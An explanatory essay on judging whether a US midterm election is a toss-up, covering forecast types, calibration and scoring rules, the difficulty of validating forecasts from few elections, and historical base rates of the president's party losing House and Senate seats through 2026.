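# Judging whether a midterm election is a toss-up: base rates, calibration and how forecasts should change during a campaign

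## What a midterm forecast says, and three meanings of "toss-up"

A US midterm election takes place in November, halfway through the president's four-year term. Voters choose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, so control of Congress can change while the president stays in office. For months beforehand, forecasters publish the probability of such a change. In early summer, someone usually calls one chamber or the other a toss-up. Whether that is right depends on how often the president's party loses ground at midterms, how accurate forecasts are that far ahead, and how much can change before November. It also depends on which of three meanings of "toss-up" is intended.

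The House has 435 seats, all up for election every two years, so a majority takes 218. The Senate has 100 members who serve six-year terms. A midterm fills 33 or 34 of those seats plus any vacated early, which made 35 in both 2022 and 2026. Because the vice-president breaks ties in the Senate, the president's party can control it with 50 seats, while the opposition needs 51. Before the 2022 midterm the Senate was split 50–50, and Democrats controlled it through Vice-President Kamala Harris's tie-breaking vote, as The Conversation's *Republicans gain in US midterm polls with three weeks until election* explained. Republicans needed to gain one seat. In 2026 Democrats were the opposition and needed 51 seats.

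Control of a chamber matters more than the size of the majority, because the party with the most seats runs the committees and decides what comes to a vote, even if it leads by only one seat. In early 2026 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers, and the Center for Political Studies' *Prospects for the 2026 Congressional Elections* pointed out that a Democratic House would scrutinize the Trump administration more through hearings. Forecasters therefore give a party's chance of winning a majority in a chamber, called the control probability, separately from the number of seats they expect it to win.

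### The kinds of forecast

Most of the data in a midterm forecast comes from polls. The generic ballot is a national poll question asking which party's House candidate people will vote for. Presidential approval is the share of people who tell pollsters that the president is doing a good job. Approval is also one of the fundamentals, a loose term for predictors other than polls of the contest itself, such as past votes in a state or district, incumbency and the economy.

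A polling average describes current opinion, while a forecast gives the chance of winning. A candidate at 51% in the polls may have a 75% chance of winning, as Nathaniel Rakich (2026) notes in *A field guide to 2026 election forecasts*. Statistical models estimate that chance by simulating the election many times. The 2026 midterm model at Silver Bulletin, the newsletter of Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, combines polls, fundamentals and expert opinion, then simulates 40,000 elections at every update. A party's chance of winning control is the share of those simulations in which it wins the seats it needs. FiveThirtyEight used the same method in 2022 and showed readers a sample of 100 simulations. On 1 November, Republicans won their 51st seat in 50 of the 100, according to AllSides' *FiveThirtyEight projection shows dead heat in race for control of Senate*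 (2022).

Race ratings come from experts who sort individual seats into categories such as Safe, Likely, Leans and Toss-up. A toss-up rating applies to one seat, not to control of the chamber. In June 2026 Kyle Kondik and J. Miles Coleman, in *The Senate*, rated four Senate seats as toss-ups but still made Republicans the favourites for the majority, because Democrats had to win all four. Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket are betting sites whose prices also work as probabilities, though they come from bettors' opinions rather than a statistical model.

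### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls the fight for a chamber a toss-up may mean that each party has a nearly 50% chance of winning, that the result will be close, or just that they don't know enough to say who will win.

Sometimes all three meanings apply at once, which is probably why people rarely separate them. On the eve of the 2024 election, the raters at Sabato's Crystal Ball, where Kondik and Coleman work, wrote that the House had been a toss-up for essentially the whole campaign. Their final ratings had Democrats ahead by 218 seats to 217, the narrowest possible majority, and they made the prediction "with little confidence", according to The Hill's *Election forecaster predicts 218-217 House*.

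An invented case pulls the meanings apart. Suppose the polls put a party 2 points ahead in the contest that will decide the majority. Suppose also that the errors of such polls follow the bell-shaped normal curve, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 4 points, so that about two errors in three are smaller than 4 points. The party loses only if the polls have flattered it by more than 2 points, which is half a standard deviation. Its chance of winning is

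Φ(expected margin ÷ standard deviation of the error) = Φ(2 ÷ 4) ≈ 0.69,

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above the centre. Now let the polls be much better, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The expected margin is still 2 points, but the chance becomes Φ(2), or about 98%. Both races are close in the sense that the parties should finish near each other. Only the first is anywhere near a toss-up in the sense of chance, and even there 69% is a stretch.

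Conversely, a 50% forecast is compatible with a rout. If the expected margin is zero and the standard deviation is 4 points, each party has a 50% chance, yet the final margin will exceed 4 points about one time in three and will be under 1 point only about one time in five. At one stage of the 2026 campaign, FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* described full Democratic control of Congress as "a pure toss-up". Its model had Democrats winning the national House vote by about 7 points, and they needed a lead of roughly 6 to 7 points to be favourites in both chambers. They won the vote by about 14 points and took both chambers easily. Critics can fairly say that the expected margin was much too low, but not that the forecaster promised a close finish.

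People may also call a race a toss-up because they don't know the odds. Someone who has heard about the 2-point lead but doesn't know how wrong polls tend to be can't choose between 69% and 98%. They can reasonably decline to give a probability, but their ignorance doesn't justify saying 50%, because any lead puts the leader above 50% as long as errors are equally likely in either direction. Doubling the standard deviation from 4 points to 8 lowers the favourite's chance only from 69% to 60%, and lowering it to 55% takes a standard deviation of about 16 points, far more than anyone expects for a late poll. The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science that a forecaster who finds a probability too high should consider changing the expected result as well as widening the uncertainty around it.

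People also mistake disagreement between forecasters for a toss-up. Before the 2014 midterm, Mother Jones' *The November Midterm Election is Anyone's Game* listed three models of the Senate. One gave Republicans a 77% chance of winning control, another gave them 43%, and the third was close to even. The writer concluded, "I don't know what to think." That was reasonable, but a reader who had to act could have averaged the three to get a rough estimate of 57%.

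Readers are bad at converting between a candidate's chance of winning and vote share. Urminsky, Shen and Nero (2018), in *High Chances and Close Margins*, showed 1,244 Americans FiveThirtyEight's forecasts during the 2016 presidential campaign. Those who saw Hillary Clinton's chance of winning, about 75% on average, guessed that her predicted vote share was 61%, when it was about 53%. Those who saw her predicted vote share guessed that her chance of winning was 59%, when the forecast was 74%.

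The researchers also ran a version with red and green marbles in a jar, because people outside FiveThirtyEight might not know how its two numbers fitted together. With marbles, the right answer follows from the rules of probability. People were paid for accuracy but made the same errors. A single forecast can therefore look like a toss-up to someone who reads the margin and like an easy win to someone who reads the chance of winning.

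### Why 50% is a definite claim

After the 2024 presidential election, Ben Recht and Leif Weatherby wrote that "2024 was the year the election forecasters gave up", because the final forecasts were so close to 50-50. Gelman replied in *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) that nobody accuses the National Weather Service of giving up when it announces a 50% chance of rain. Recht and Weatherby also complained that the race "was supposed to be razor thin", yet Donald Trump won every swing state. Gelman pointed out that, before the vote, Silver had warned that an ordinary polling error could give one candidate all seven battleground states, and FiveThirtyEight had run an article on how either candidate could win in a blowout.

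Gelman is right about this, and the point is stronger for midterms. A forecaster who says 50% is saying that both 30% and 70% are wrong. A forecaster who means it should find a bet on either party attractive at slightly better than even money. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, so a forecast does not start at even odds. Giving that party a 50% chance of holding the House means claiming that this year's evidence has made up for a poor historical record, which is quite a bold claim. Over enough forecasts, one can also check whether events given a 50% chance happen half the time, although midterms provide very few of them.

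A 60% favourite loses two times in five. Among five such favourites in unrelated contests, about two should be expected to lose, and all five will win only about 8% of the time. The Princeton Election Consortium, another forecasting site, complained that many reporters and readers see a 51% chance and "mentally round it up to 100%". To people who do this, any loss by a favourite looks like a failure of the forecast.

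The undecided need a separate vocabulary, and American intelligence analysts worked one out. In 1951 an official estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a reader at the State Department asked what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the reader. He then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

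Kent proposed that analysts say "chances about even" when they meant odds near 50%, and keep "possible" for things to which they could attach no odds. The current American standard, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), makes a related distinction between how likely an event is and how much confidence analysts have in the basis for that judgment. Analysts state both, but must not put them in the same sentence. Election commentary has no such convention, so "toss-up" can mean either that the odds are near 50% or that the forecaster has little basis for estimating them.

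### October 2022, and how wide the band should be

Silver ran into the problem during the 2022 midterm. On Friday 21 October, while still at FiveThirtyEight, he published an article called "Why I'm Telling My Friends That The Senate Is A Toss-Up". In the article, the site's model gave Democrats a 58% chance of keeping the Senate, down from 71% the month before, according to Mediaite's *Nate Silver Declares Control of the Senate a Toss-Up* and PJ Media's *GOP Momentum Continues to Hit Democrats Where It Really Hurts* (2022). Press coverage also includes figures from other dates. The Conversation reported that the model was at 61% about three weeks before the election, and according to PJ Media, a conservative site, polls released on the day of Silver's article brought it down to 55%.

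Silver defended the word by comparing it to poker, where players call a hand a "flip" if the two sides have about equal chances, even when a pair of tens would win 57% of the time. He admitted that in politics "the definition is fuzzy" and that FiveThirtyEight used the term inconsistently. For example, Mediaite's *FiveThirtyEight Now Forecasts to 50/50 Odds* shows that the site again called the Senate a toss-up when its model reached 50% shortly before the election.

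The article also made a second, less obvious argument, that the Democrats' true chance was lower than the model's 58%. Silver wrote on Twitter that he was, if anything, more pessimistic about the Democrats than the model was. The article ended, in the passage that The Democratic Strategist reprinted, with the words "Now, I honestly don't know." He was answering his own question about which party's position one would rather be in, and a bettor who has no preference between the two sides is putting the chance at 50%. So a reader could reject the poker analogy, insist that 58% is a real lead, and still accept the headline on the grounds that the true figure was lower. A reader could also accept the analogy and think 58% was correct. People who argued about whether Silver had contradicted the model were often arguing both about whether 58% counts as a toss-up and about whether 58% was the right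 figure.

Published standards differ on whether 58% is close enough to 50% to count as a toss-up. Kent's "chances about even" covers 50% give or take about 10 percentage points, so 58% qualifies. ODNI's "roughly even chance" runs from 45% to 55%, and anything from 55% to 80% is "likely", so under that standard the Democrats were likely to keep the Senate. The Economist's *The race for the Senate is very close*, a forecast of the same election, used a wider band for individual seats, labelling a seat "Uncertain" if the favourite won fewer than 65 simulations in 100. Silver, writing about the 2024 presidential race in Silver Bulletin's *55/45 is a really close race*, called a 55% chance "still basically a toss-up".

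These are conventions, and no calculation can show that one is correct. But there is a decent argument against very narrow bands. Kent first tried a scale with eleven grades and dropped it because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. The same problem applies to election models. If one day's polls can move a forecast from 58% to 55%, a label that changes at 55% will switch back and forth for reasons that have little to do with the election.

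The right width for the toss-up range also depends on how the forecast will be used. Silver puts the break-even point for an ordinary sports bet at about 52.5%, which is above 50% because of the bookmaker's cut. For a gambler who trusted the model and was offered those terms on the Senate, 58% was a good bet rather than a toss-up. A lobbying firm, by contrast, may be deciding whether to prepare for new committee chairs. If preparing costs a tenth of what the firm would lose by being unprepared, it should prepare for any outcome with more than a 10% chance. It would therefore make the same plans whether the odds were 50% to 50%, 58% to 42% or 85% to 15%.

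In the standard account, which *Projecting Confidence* (2021) sets out, a person should vote if P × B + D > C, where P is the chance that the vote decides the election, B is the benefit of the preferred side winning, D is the sense of civic duty and C is the cost of voting. P depends on how likely a near-tie is, and under the normal curve of the invented example, that likelihood falls slowly at first as one side becomes the favourite. If the standard deviation stays at 4 points, a vote in a contest with a 60% favourite is about 97% as likely to be decisive as a vote in a dead-even one. The figure is about 88% with a 69% favourite and about 14% with a 98% favourite. Someone deciding whether to vote can therefore treat any chance of winning between 40% and 60% as even, because P barely changes over that range.

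## Calibration, and how little a few elections can prove

Before deciding whether a 58% chance counts as a toss-up, a reader has to trust the 58%, and the natural check is the forecaster's record. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

A forecast can be calibrated without being very useful. Someone who gives the Democrat a 50% chance in all 435 House seats will be close to calibrated in most years, because Democrats usually win roughly half of them, but the forecast doesn't help with any particular seat. Good forecasts are also sharp, meaning their probabilities are well away from the overall average, towards 0% and 100%. Sharpness doesn't depend on the results, so a sharp forecast can still be wrong. The aim is to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

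### Reliability diagrams

The usual way to check calibration is to draw a reliability diagram. The analyst sorts past forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, then calculates the average probability stated in each bin and the share of events that happened. Each bin becomes a point, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. If the forecaster is calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. If favourites win more often than forecast, their points lie above it and the forecaster is underconfident.

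Changing the number of bins can change a calibration diagram drastically, as Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) found in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* when they plotted three months of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins. They propose using the data to set the bins. Their method orders the forecasts from lowest to highest and merges neighbouring groups wherever rain was more frequent in the lower group than in the higher one, until the frequency of rain never falls as the forecast rises. For one leading weather model, this put every forecast from about 40% to 81% into a single group, in which it rained 48% of the time, so an 80% forecast from that model meant roughly an even chance of rain.

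### The Brier and logarithmic scores

To compare two forecasters overall, analysts use a scoring rule, which turns each forecast and its result into a penalty. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability given to what happened. Analysts average either score over all of a forecaster's forecasts, and a lower average is better.

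| Stated chance | Brier if it happens | Brier if it doesn't | Log if it happens | Log if it doesn't | Average Brier if the stated chance is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.21 |
| 98% | 0.0004 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.02 |

Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters minimise their average penalty by stating the probability they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the average penalty is

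q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p equals q. Some reasonable-looking penalties fail this test. With absolute error, the plain distance between p and o, someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so it pays to exaggerate.

The 2016 presidential election shows how the Brier and logarithmic scores differ. On election morning FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance, The New York Times 91%, The Huffington Post 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium 99%, according to *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017). Clinton lost, so the forecasts' Brier penalties were 0.52, 0.83, 0.96 and 0.98, and their logarithmic penalties were 1.27, 2.41, 3.91 and 4.61. The logarithmic score separates the last two forecasts more clearly than the Brier score does,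 because a 99% forecast leaves the other side half the chance that a 98% forecast does.

### Why a calibrated forecaster doesn't score zero

People often treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, and expect a perfectly calibrated forecaster to score zero. In fact the score combines three quantities:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To get them, we group forecasts with the same stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often the event happened in that group. Despite its name, it measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, f. It is high when the forecaster has separated likely winners from likely losers. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), which depends only on the events and is largest, at 0.25, when they happen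 half the time.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example that is easy to apply to elections. Suppose Democrats have a 90% chance in each of 50 seats and a 10% chance in each of another 50, and they win 45 of the first 50 and 5 of the second.

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
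| 90% and 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 98% and 2% | 0.006 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.096 |

A forecaster who says 50% for every seat is perfectly calibrated, since Democrats win half of the 100 seats, but the forecasts are useless. One who says 90% or 10% is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09, because candidates with a 10% chance sometimes win. To score zero, a forecaster would have to say 0% or 100% every time and never be wrong. The forecaster who says 98% or 2% is overconfident but does far better than the one who says 50%, because knowing which party is favored in each seat matters much more here than getting the last few percentage points right.

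### Hundreds of seats, about ten elections

A midterm decides control of only two chambers, so forecasters usually show their calibration on individual seats. FiftyPlusOne published an unusually detailed record when it launched its 2026 model. To reconstruct a July 2018 forecast, for example, it used only the polls, ratings and fundraising reports available by then, and estimated the model from earlier elections. Across 2,129 of these out-of-sample forecasts (1,959 for the House and 170 for the Senate), the favourite lost 83 times. The model had given the favourite less than a 65% chance in 75 of those 83 upsets. The Brier scores were 0.029 for the House and 0.049 for the Senate.

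These are good numbers, but most House seats are easy to predict. Suppose 385 of the 435 are so safe that anyone can name the winner with certainty, and a forecaster says 50% in each of the other 50. The Brier score is then 50 × 0.25 ÷ 435, or 0.029, the same as FiftyPlusOne's. Its model may well do better than guesswork in close seats, but we can't tell from the overall score.

FiftyPlusOne also checked calibration over the whole campaign, starting 200 days before each election. Candidates to whom the model gave a 75% chance won about 82% of the time, so it was somewhat underconfident. This 7-point gap is much weaker evidence than the thousands of forecasts behind it would suggest, because errors in forecasts for different seats tend to be correlated.

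If polls overstate Democrats in one Pennsylvania district, they probably overstate them in Ohio and Michigan too. In the extreme case, a party has a 70% chance of winning each of 40 seats, and it always wins either all of them or none. It then wins all 40 in seven elections out of ten and none in the other three. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the success rate in any single election is either 100% or 0%, so the 40 seats together provide only one independent test of the forecasts.

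Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, give a formula for the milder cases. Suppose a forecaster calls N contests in each of T elections, and that whether one call is right has a correlation of ρ with whether any other call in the same election is right. The variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is

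σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T,

where σ² is the variance for a single call. More seats shrink the part with N in it and do nothing to the rest. If ρ is 0.1, a figure chosen only for illustration, ten elections with 435 seats each are worth about 98 independent results, and an infinite number of seats would be worth 100. Even if all 98 were cases in which the model said 75%, luck alone would produce a gap of 7 points or more about one time in nine.

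FiftyPlusOne allowed for this in its model. It collected roughly 100,000 past errors, one for each seat in each week, and split each into parts shared nationally, by chamber, by region and by similar districts, plus a part unique to the seat. It then fitted a bell-shaped curve with fat tails, and based the fatness of the tails on the number of past elections instead of the number of errors, because "we have only watched about ten elections actually happen."

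Seat-level calibration also doesn't measure how closely results in different seats move together, which matters most for control. Suppose a party has a 55% chance in each of 101 close seats and needs 51 of them for a majority. If the seats are independent, its chance of a majority is about 84%. If it will win either all of them or none, its chance is 55%. Two models could give identical probabilities for every seat, and so have identical reliability diagrams, even though control was a toss-up under one and the party was a strong favourite under the other.

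Another weakness of a backtest is that the model's designer already knows how the old elections turned out. FiftyPlusOne's model gives polls extra weight when a race is heavily polled and the polls disagree sharply with the other evidence. According to FiftyPlusOne, this helped the model anticipate Democratic Senate wins in Republican states in 2012. The rule is sensible, but it's hard to know whether anyone would have chosen it before 2012. FiftyPlusOne concedes that only forecasts of future elections can prove the model. It froze the code in July 2026, so that year's midterm was the first real test.

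### How many midterms it would take

Suppose a forecaster always gives the favourite a 70% chance of winning a chamber, a rival always says 50%, and the forecaster who says 70% is right. Each time the favourite wins, the odds that 70% is the true figure rise by a factor of 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4. Each time the favourite loses, they fall by a factor of 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. In natural logarithms, the average gain per result is

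0.7 × ln(1.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.6) ≈ 0.082.

Someone who starts with no preference between the two forecasters and wants odds of 20 to 1 needs a total of ln(20), or about 3.0. That takes about 36 results, which at two chambers per midterm means 18 midterms, or about 70 years.

Even that estimate is optimistic. It is only an average, and after 36 results the evidence would still favor the wrong forecaster about one time in eleven. House and Senate forecasts in a given year also tend to miss in the same direction. If the two chambers always went the same way, the wait would be twice as long. Telling 70% from 60%, a narrower gap than 70% from 50%, would take about 139 independent results, or nearly 280 years of midterms.

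Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) describe the same problem differently in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*. If ten independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, the share that happen has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so anything from five to nine successes is compatible with good calibration.

Overconfidence is much easier to detect in extreme forecasts. FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton a 72% chance of winning and Donald Trump 28%, while the Princeton Election Consortium gave her 99% and him 1%, so her loss favoured FiveThirtyEight's forecast by 28 to 1. It favoured 72% over 91% by only about 3 to 1. A few elections can show that a forecaster who keeps announcing near-certainties is overconfident, but they can't show whether 50% or 60% is the better forecast, and disagreements about toss-ups are nearly always about differences that small.

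### Decades to millennia

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood calculated similar waiting times for presidential elections, which also come every four years. They compared a forecaster who picks winners correctly with some fixed probability to a pundit who flips a coin, and asked how many elections it would take before the forecaster had a 95% chance of being ahead. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time would need 6 elections, or 24 years. One who is right 75% of the time, which was FiveThirtyEight's record over four elections, would need 96 years, and one who is right 55% of the time would need 2,236 years.

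Grimmer and colleagues then replaced picks with probabilities. The true chance was always 89%, and they compared the Brier score of a forecaster who always said 89% with those of less accurate rivals. It took 28 years to beat a rival who said 50%, 204 years to beat one who said 75%, and 2,588 years to beat one who said 85%. They also mistakenly state that the forecaster who says 89% has the lowest expected absolute error. As explained earlier, someone who said 100% would do better on that measure. The Brier results don't depend on this claim.

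Their most realistic test used all the states. They treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth, drew whole maps of results from it, including the correlations between states, and repeated the same election for 4,000 simulated years. On the state-level Brier score, which the paper labels "calibration", it took 84 years to reliably distinguish the true model from The Economist's forecast and 56 years to distinguish it from FiveThirtyEight's outdated 2016 forecast. On absolute error in the electoral vote, 4,000 years weren't enough to distinguish it from The Economist's. Telling forecasts apart would be even harder with real elections, because conditions change from one to the next.

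*Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (Gelman, 2024) collects some of the forecasters' replies. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight argued that a monkey would score terribly on state results because it doesn't know that Wyoming will vote Republican and Connecticut Democratic. State results can therefore quickly show that a forecaster is better than a coin-flipper, but that is an easy test. Morris suggested a harder one, which is to compare the forecaster with a pundit who assumes that each state will vote as it did last time. The midterm equivalent is someone who assumes that each House seat will go to the party that won it last time. Beating that person would mean more, though shared error would still limit how quickly anyone could establish it.

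Another possible answer is to score every day of the campaign instead of only the last. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) does this for the final month of the 2024 presidential race. Polymarket, a prediction market, had an average Brier score of 0.166, better than the 0.241 to 0.252 of the three poll-based models. But all of these daily scores depend on a single result, Trump's win. Polymarket had averaged 59.5% for Trump, while the models were at 50% or 51%. If Kamala Harris had won, the same forecasts would have given Polymarket a score of about 0.35, and the models would have beaten it easily.

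The scores for control of the House in 2024 are even less informative. Over 21 days, FiveThirtyEight scored 0.233 and the prediction market Kalshi scored 0.264, equivalent to giving the Republicans, who won, chances of about 52% and 49%. Both forecasts were close to a toss-up, and their ranking depends on a difference of about three percentage points and the result of one election.

Daily scoring can also reward mistakes. In *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025) argue that when a flawed model's probability moves away and then predictably returns, the model's score improves if the temporary move happens to favour the eventual winner. Silver Bulletin's 2024 forecast may be an example. It assumed that the Democratic convention would temporarily lift Harris's poll numbers, so it discounted them. No lift came, so Trump's probability drifted up for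 about two weeks and then back down. Because Trump won, including those weeks in an average would improve the model's score.

Sethi and colleagues prefer to test a model by whether a trader who believed it would have made money betting against the market. None of the three models they studied beat the market on the presidency by that test, though some beat it convincingly in less visible races. The test deals with the predictable swings but doesn't increase the number of elections. Gelman (2025), in a blog post about the paper, called the comparison "a sample of size 1", and added that The Economist's model, which he had helped to build, would probably have done better if the team had adopted a colleague's alternative design. If one modelling choice can change the result, the result is weak evidence about models in general.

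The best reply to Grimmer and colleagues is Gelman's, which is to score forecasts on the predicted vote margin instead of the winner. In 1984, for example, the Republicans were heavy favourites and won in a landslide. Someone flipping a coin had a 50% chance of naming the winner, but a forecast of a tied vote would have been far off.

In the invented case from the previous section, a party is forecast to be ahead by 2 points, with a standard deviation of 4. If that forecast is right and a rival predicts a tie with the same standard deviation, reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right one takes about 40 elections using only who won, and about 24 using the margins. If the true lead is 16 points, one election is normally enough using the margin, while about five are needed using only the winner. Margins therefore help a lot in showing that forecasters can recognise a landslide, but only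 modestly in the close contests where people argue about toss-ups.

Gelman agrees with the critics about those contests. He says "N is just too small" for accuracy to show which of several reasonable forecasts is best. A dispute over whether a party has a 50% or a 60% chance of taking the House must therefore be about what went into the two figures, starting with how much weight each forecast puts on the tendency of the president's party to lose seats.

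## The president's party usually loses seats: what the base rate supports

Between 1934 and 2022 the United States held 23 midterms, and the president's party lost House seats in 20 of them. It gained seats in 1934, 1998 and 2002, under Franklin Roosevelt, Bill Clinton and George W. Bush. In 2026 Republicans lost at least 45 seats, bringing the total to 21 losses in 24 midterms. That frequency is a base rate, which a forecaster can calculate before looking at any polls, and it makes a loss of seats very likely. But when the president's party held a House majority going into a midterm, it lost that majority only about half the time.

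### The record in both chambers

*Congressional Elections* (2026), a set of tables from the Brookings think tank, lists the House seats the president's party gained or lost at every midterm since 1862. From 1934 to 2022, the party's losses ranged from 4 seats in 1962 to 72 in 1938, with a median of 29. If the three midterms in which it gained seats are included, the median result is a loss of 26.

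There isn't really a typical loss, though. Fortune (2026) grouped the 20 midterms from 1946 to 2022 by the size of the seat change and found six changes of fewer than 10 seats, seven between 11 and 39, and seven above 40. So the base rate is a much better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

Other lists differ by a few seats, partly because Brookings compares each result with the previous general election and leaves out seats that changed hands in between. The Center for Political Studies, for example, gives a loss of 81 seats for 1938. The two lists always agree on which party lost ground. Older figures need more care. The Brookings tables show the president's party gaining nine seats in 1902, but the House had just grown, and the opposition gained 25.

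Twenty-three elections is also a small sample. If each midterm were an independent draw with the same chance of a loss, 20 losses would be compatible with a true chance of about 68% to 95%.

The Senate pattern is weaker. Over the same 23 midterms, the president's party lost Senate seats 15 times, gained seven times and broke even in 1998. Its losses ranged from 1 to 12 seats, with a median of 6. Only a third of the seats are up at a time, and most were last contested six years earlier, in a different political climate. The states may also lean heavily one way. In 2018, for example, Republicans lost 42 House seats but gained one in the Senate.

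Brookings' *What history tells us about the 2026 midterm elections* (2025) pointed out that Republicans were defending 22 Senate seats to the Democrats' 13, but only one Republican incumbent was running in a state Kamala Harris had carried. A forecaster can learn more about the Senate from which states are voting than from the 15-in-23 record.

### Losing votes, losing seats and losing control

The president's party loses vote share more consistently than it loses seats. In the Brookings tables of the national House vote, its share fell in 19 of the 20 midterms from 1946 to 2022. The median fall was 3.4 percentage points of the two-party vote, and the only gain came in 2002. In 1998, a well-known exception to the pattern of seat losses, Clinton's Democrats gained four seats, but their share of the vote slipped by 0.3 points.

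Democrats won 56.1% of the vote in the 2026 midterms, their largest midterm share since 1974, according to provisional results in *Democrats win biggest midterm vote share since Watergate* (King, 2026). The Republican share of the two-party vote fell by more than 8 points, close to the largest midterm fall in the tables, the 9 points Democrats lost in 2010.

A party can lose dozens of seats and still keep its majority. The table lists every midterm since 1934 in which the president's party went into the election with a House majority. "Spare seats" are the seats the party won at the previous election beyond the 218 needed for a majority.

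| Midterm | President's party | Spare seats | Change in seats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | Democratic | 95 | +9 | Kept |
| 1938 | Democratic | 116 | −72 | Kept |
| 1942 | Democratic | 49 | −44 | Kept |
| 1946 | Democratic | 25 | −55 | Lost |
| 1950 | Democratic | 45 | −28 | Kept |
| 1954 | Republican | 3 | −18 | Lost |
| 1962 | Democratic | 44 | −4 | Kept |
| 1966 | Democratic | 77 | −48 | Kept |
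| 1978 | Democratic | 74 | −15 | Kept |
| 1994 | Democratic | 40 | −54 | Lost |
| 2002 | Republican | 3 | +8 | Kept |
| 2006 | Republican | 14 | −30 | Lost |
| 2010 | Democratic | 39 | −64 | Lost |
| 2018 | Republican | 23 | −42 | Lost |
| 2022 | Democratic | 4 | −9 | Lost |
| 2026 | Republican | 2 | −45 to −47 | Lost |

Up to 2022 the president's party lost the House in 7 of the 15 midterms it entered with a majority, or 47%. Including 2026, the figure is half. (In the Senate it lost control in 6 of 17 cases up to 2022, and again in 2026.) "Toss-up" would still have been a poor forecast for nearly all of these House elections, because the 47% combines parties that had dozens of seats to spare, and in one case more than 100, with parties that had three or four.

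### Which past elections to count

A better method is to apply each of the 23 midterm seat changes from 1934 to 2022 to the majority the president's party holds. A party that could lose two seats and keep its majority, as Republicans could going into 2026, would have lost the House in 20 of the 23 cases, or 87%. With 23 seats to spare, as Republicans had in 2018, it would have lost the House in 12 cases, or 52%. With 40 to spare it would have lost in nine cases, and with 75 in none.

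This assumes that a party's losses don't depend on how many seats it holds, which isn't quite true. A party with many seats usually holds some that it won only in a good year, and those are the easiest to lose. For this reason Abramowitz's *Generic Ballot Model Gives Democrats Strong Chance to Take Back House* includes the number of seats the president's party is defending. In midterms from 1946 to 2022, the president's party lost an average of 30 seats when it held the House beforehand and about 20 when it didn't.

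However, the share of seats held beforehand accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in losses across those 20 midterms. Republicans were already in the minority before the 1958 and 1974 midterms, and they still lost 48 seats each time.

Counts of vulnerable seats can also mislead. In August 2025 the Brookings commentary listed 29 Republican seats as being at some risk, based on ratings from the Cook Political Report, a newsletter that rates individual races. Republicans later lost at least 45 seats. Having few seats at obvious risk gives a party some protection against an ordinary swing but little against a large one.

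The president's party has lost seats in 37 of 41 midterms since 1862, 20 of 23 since 1934, and 18 of 20 since 1946, so the choice of period hardly affects the record on seats. It matters much more for control of the House. From 1934 to 1990, the president's party lost its majority in 2 of the 9 midterms in which it had one, compared with 5 of 6 from 1994 to 2022. For most of the earlier period, Democrats had majorities large enough to survive a bad midterm, and neither party has had majorities that safe for long since. The later period is the better guide to control, though six elections are a very small sample.

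A count by party has the same weakness. According to Fisher's *US midterms 2026* (2026), Democrats have won the House at every midterm under a Republican president since 1954 except 2002. This is weaker evidence for 2026 than it looks, because at six of those midterms, from 1958 to 1990, Democrats already held the House and kept it. They took it from Republicans only in 1954, 2006 and 2018.

Because 2026 falls in Donald Trump's second term, it could be counted either as a second-term midterm or as the first midterm after a party regains the White House. The choice made no material difference to the forecast, since the president's party has lost an average of 23 seats in second-term midterms since 1946 and 24 in midterms that followed a change of party.

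Redistricting mattered more, because several states redrew their districts mid-decade before 2026, mostly to Republicans' advantage. Fisher cites a Washington Post calculation that Democrats would win 235 seats under the 2024 map if they took all the most competitive districts, but only 223 under the new one. If those 12 seats are added to the Republicans' cushion, it rises from 2 seats to 14, and the share of past midterms with losses large enough to cost them the House falls from 87% to 61%.

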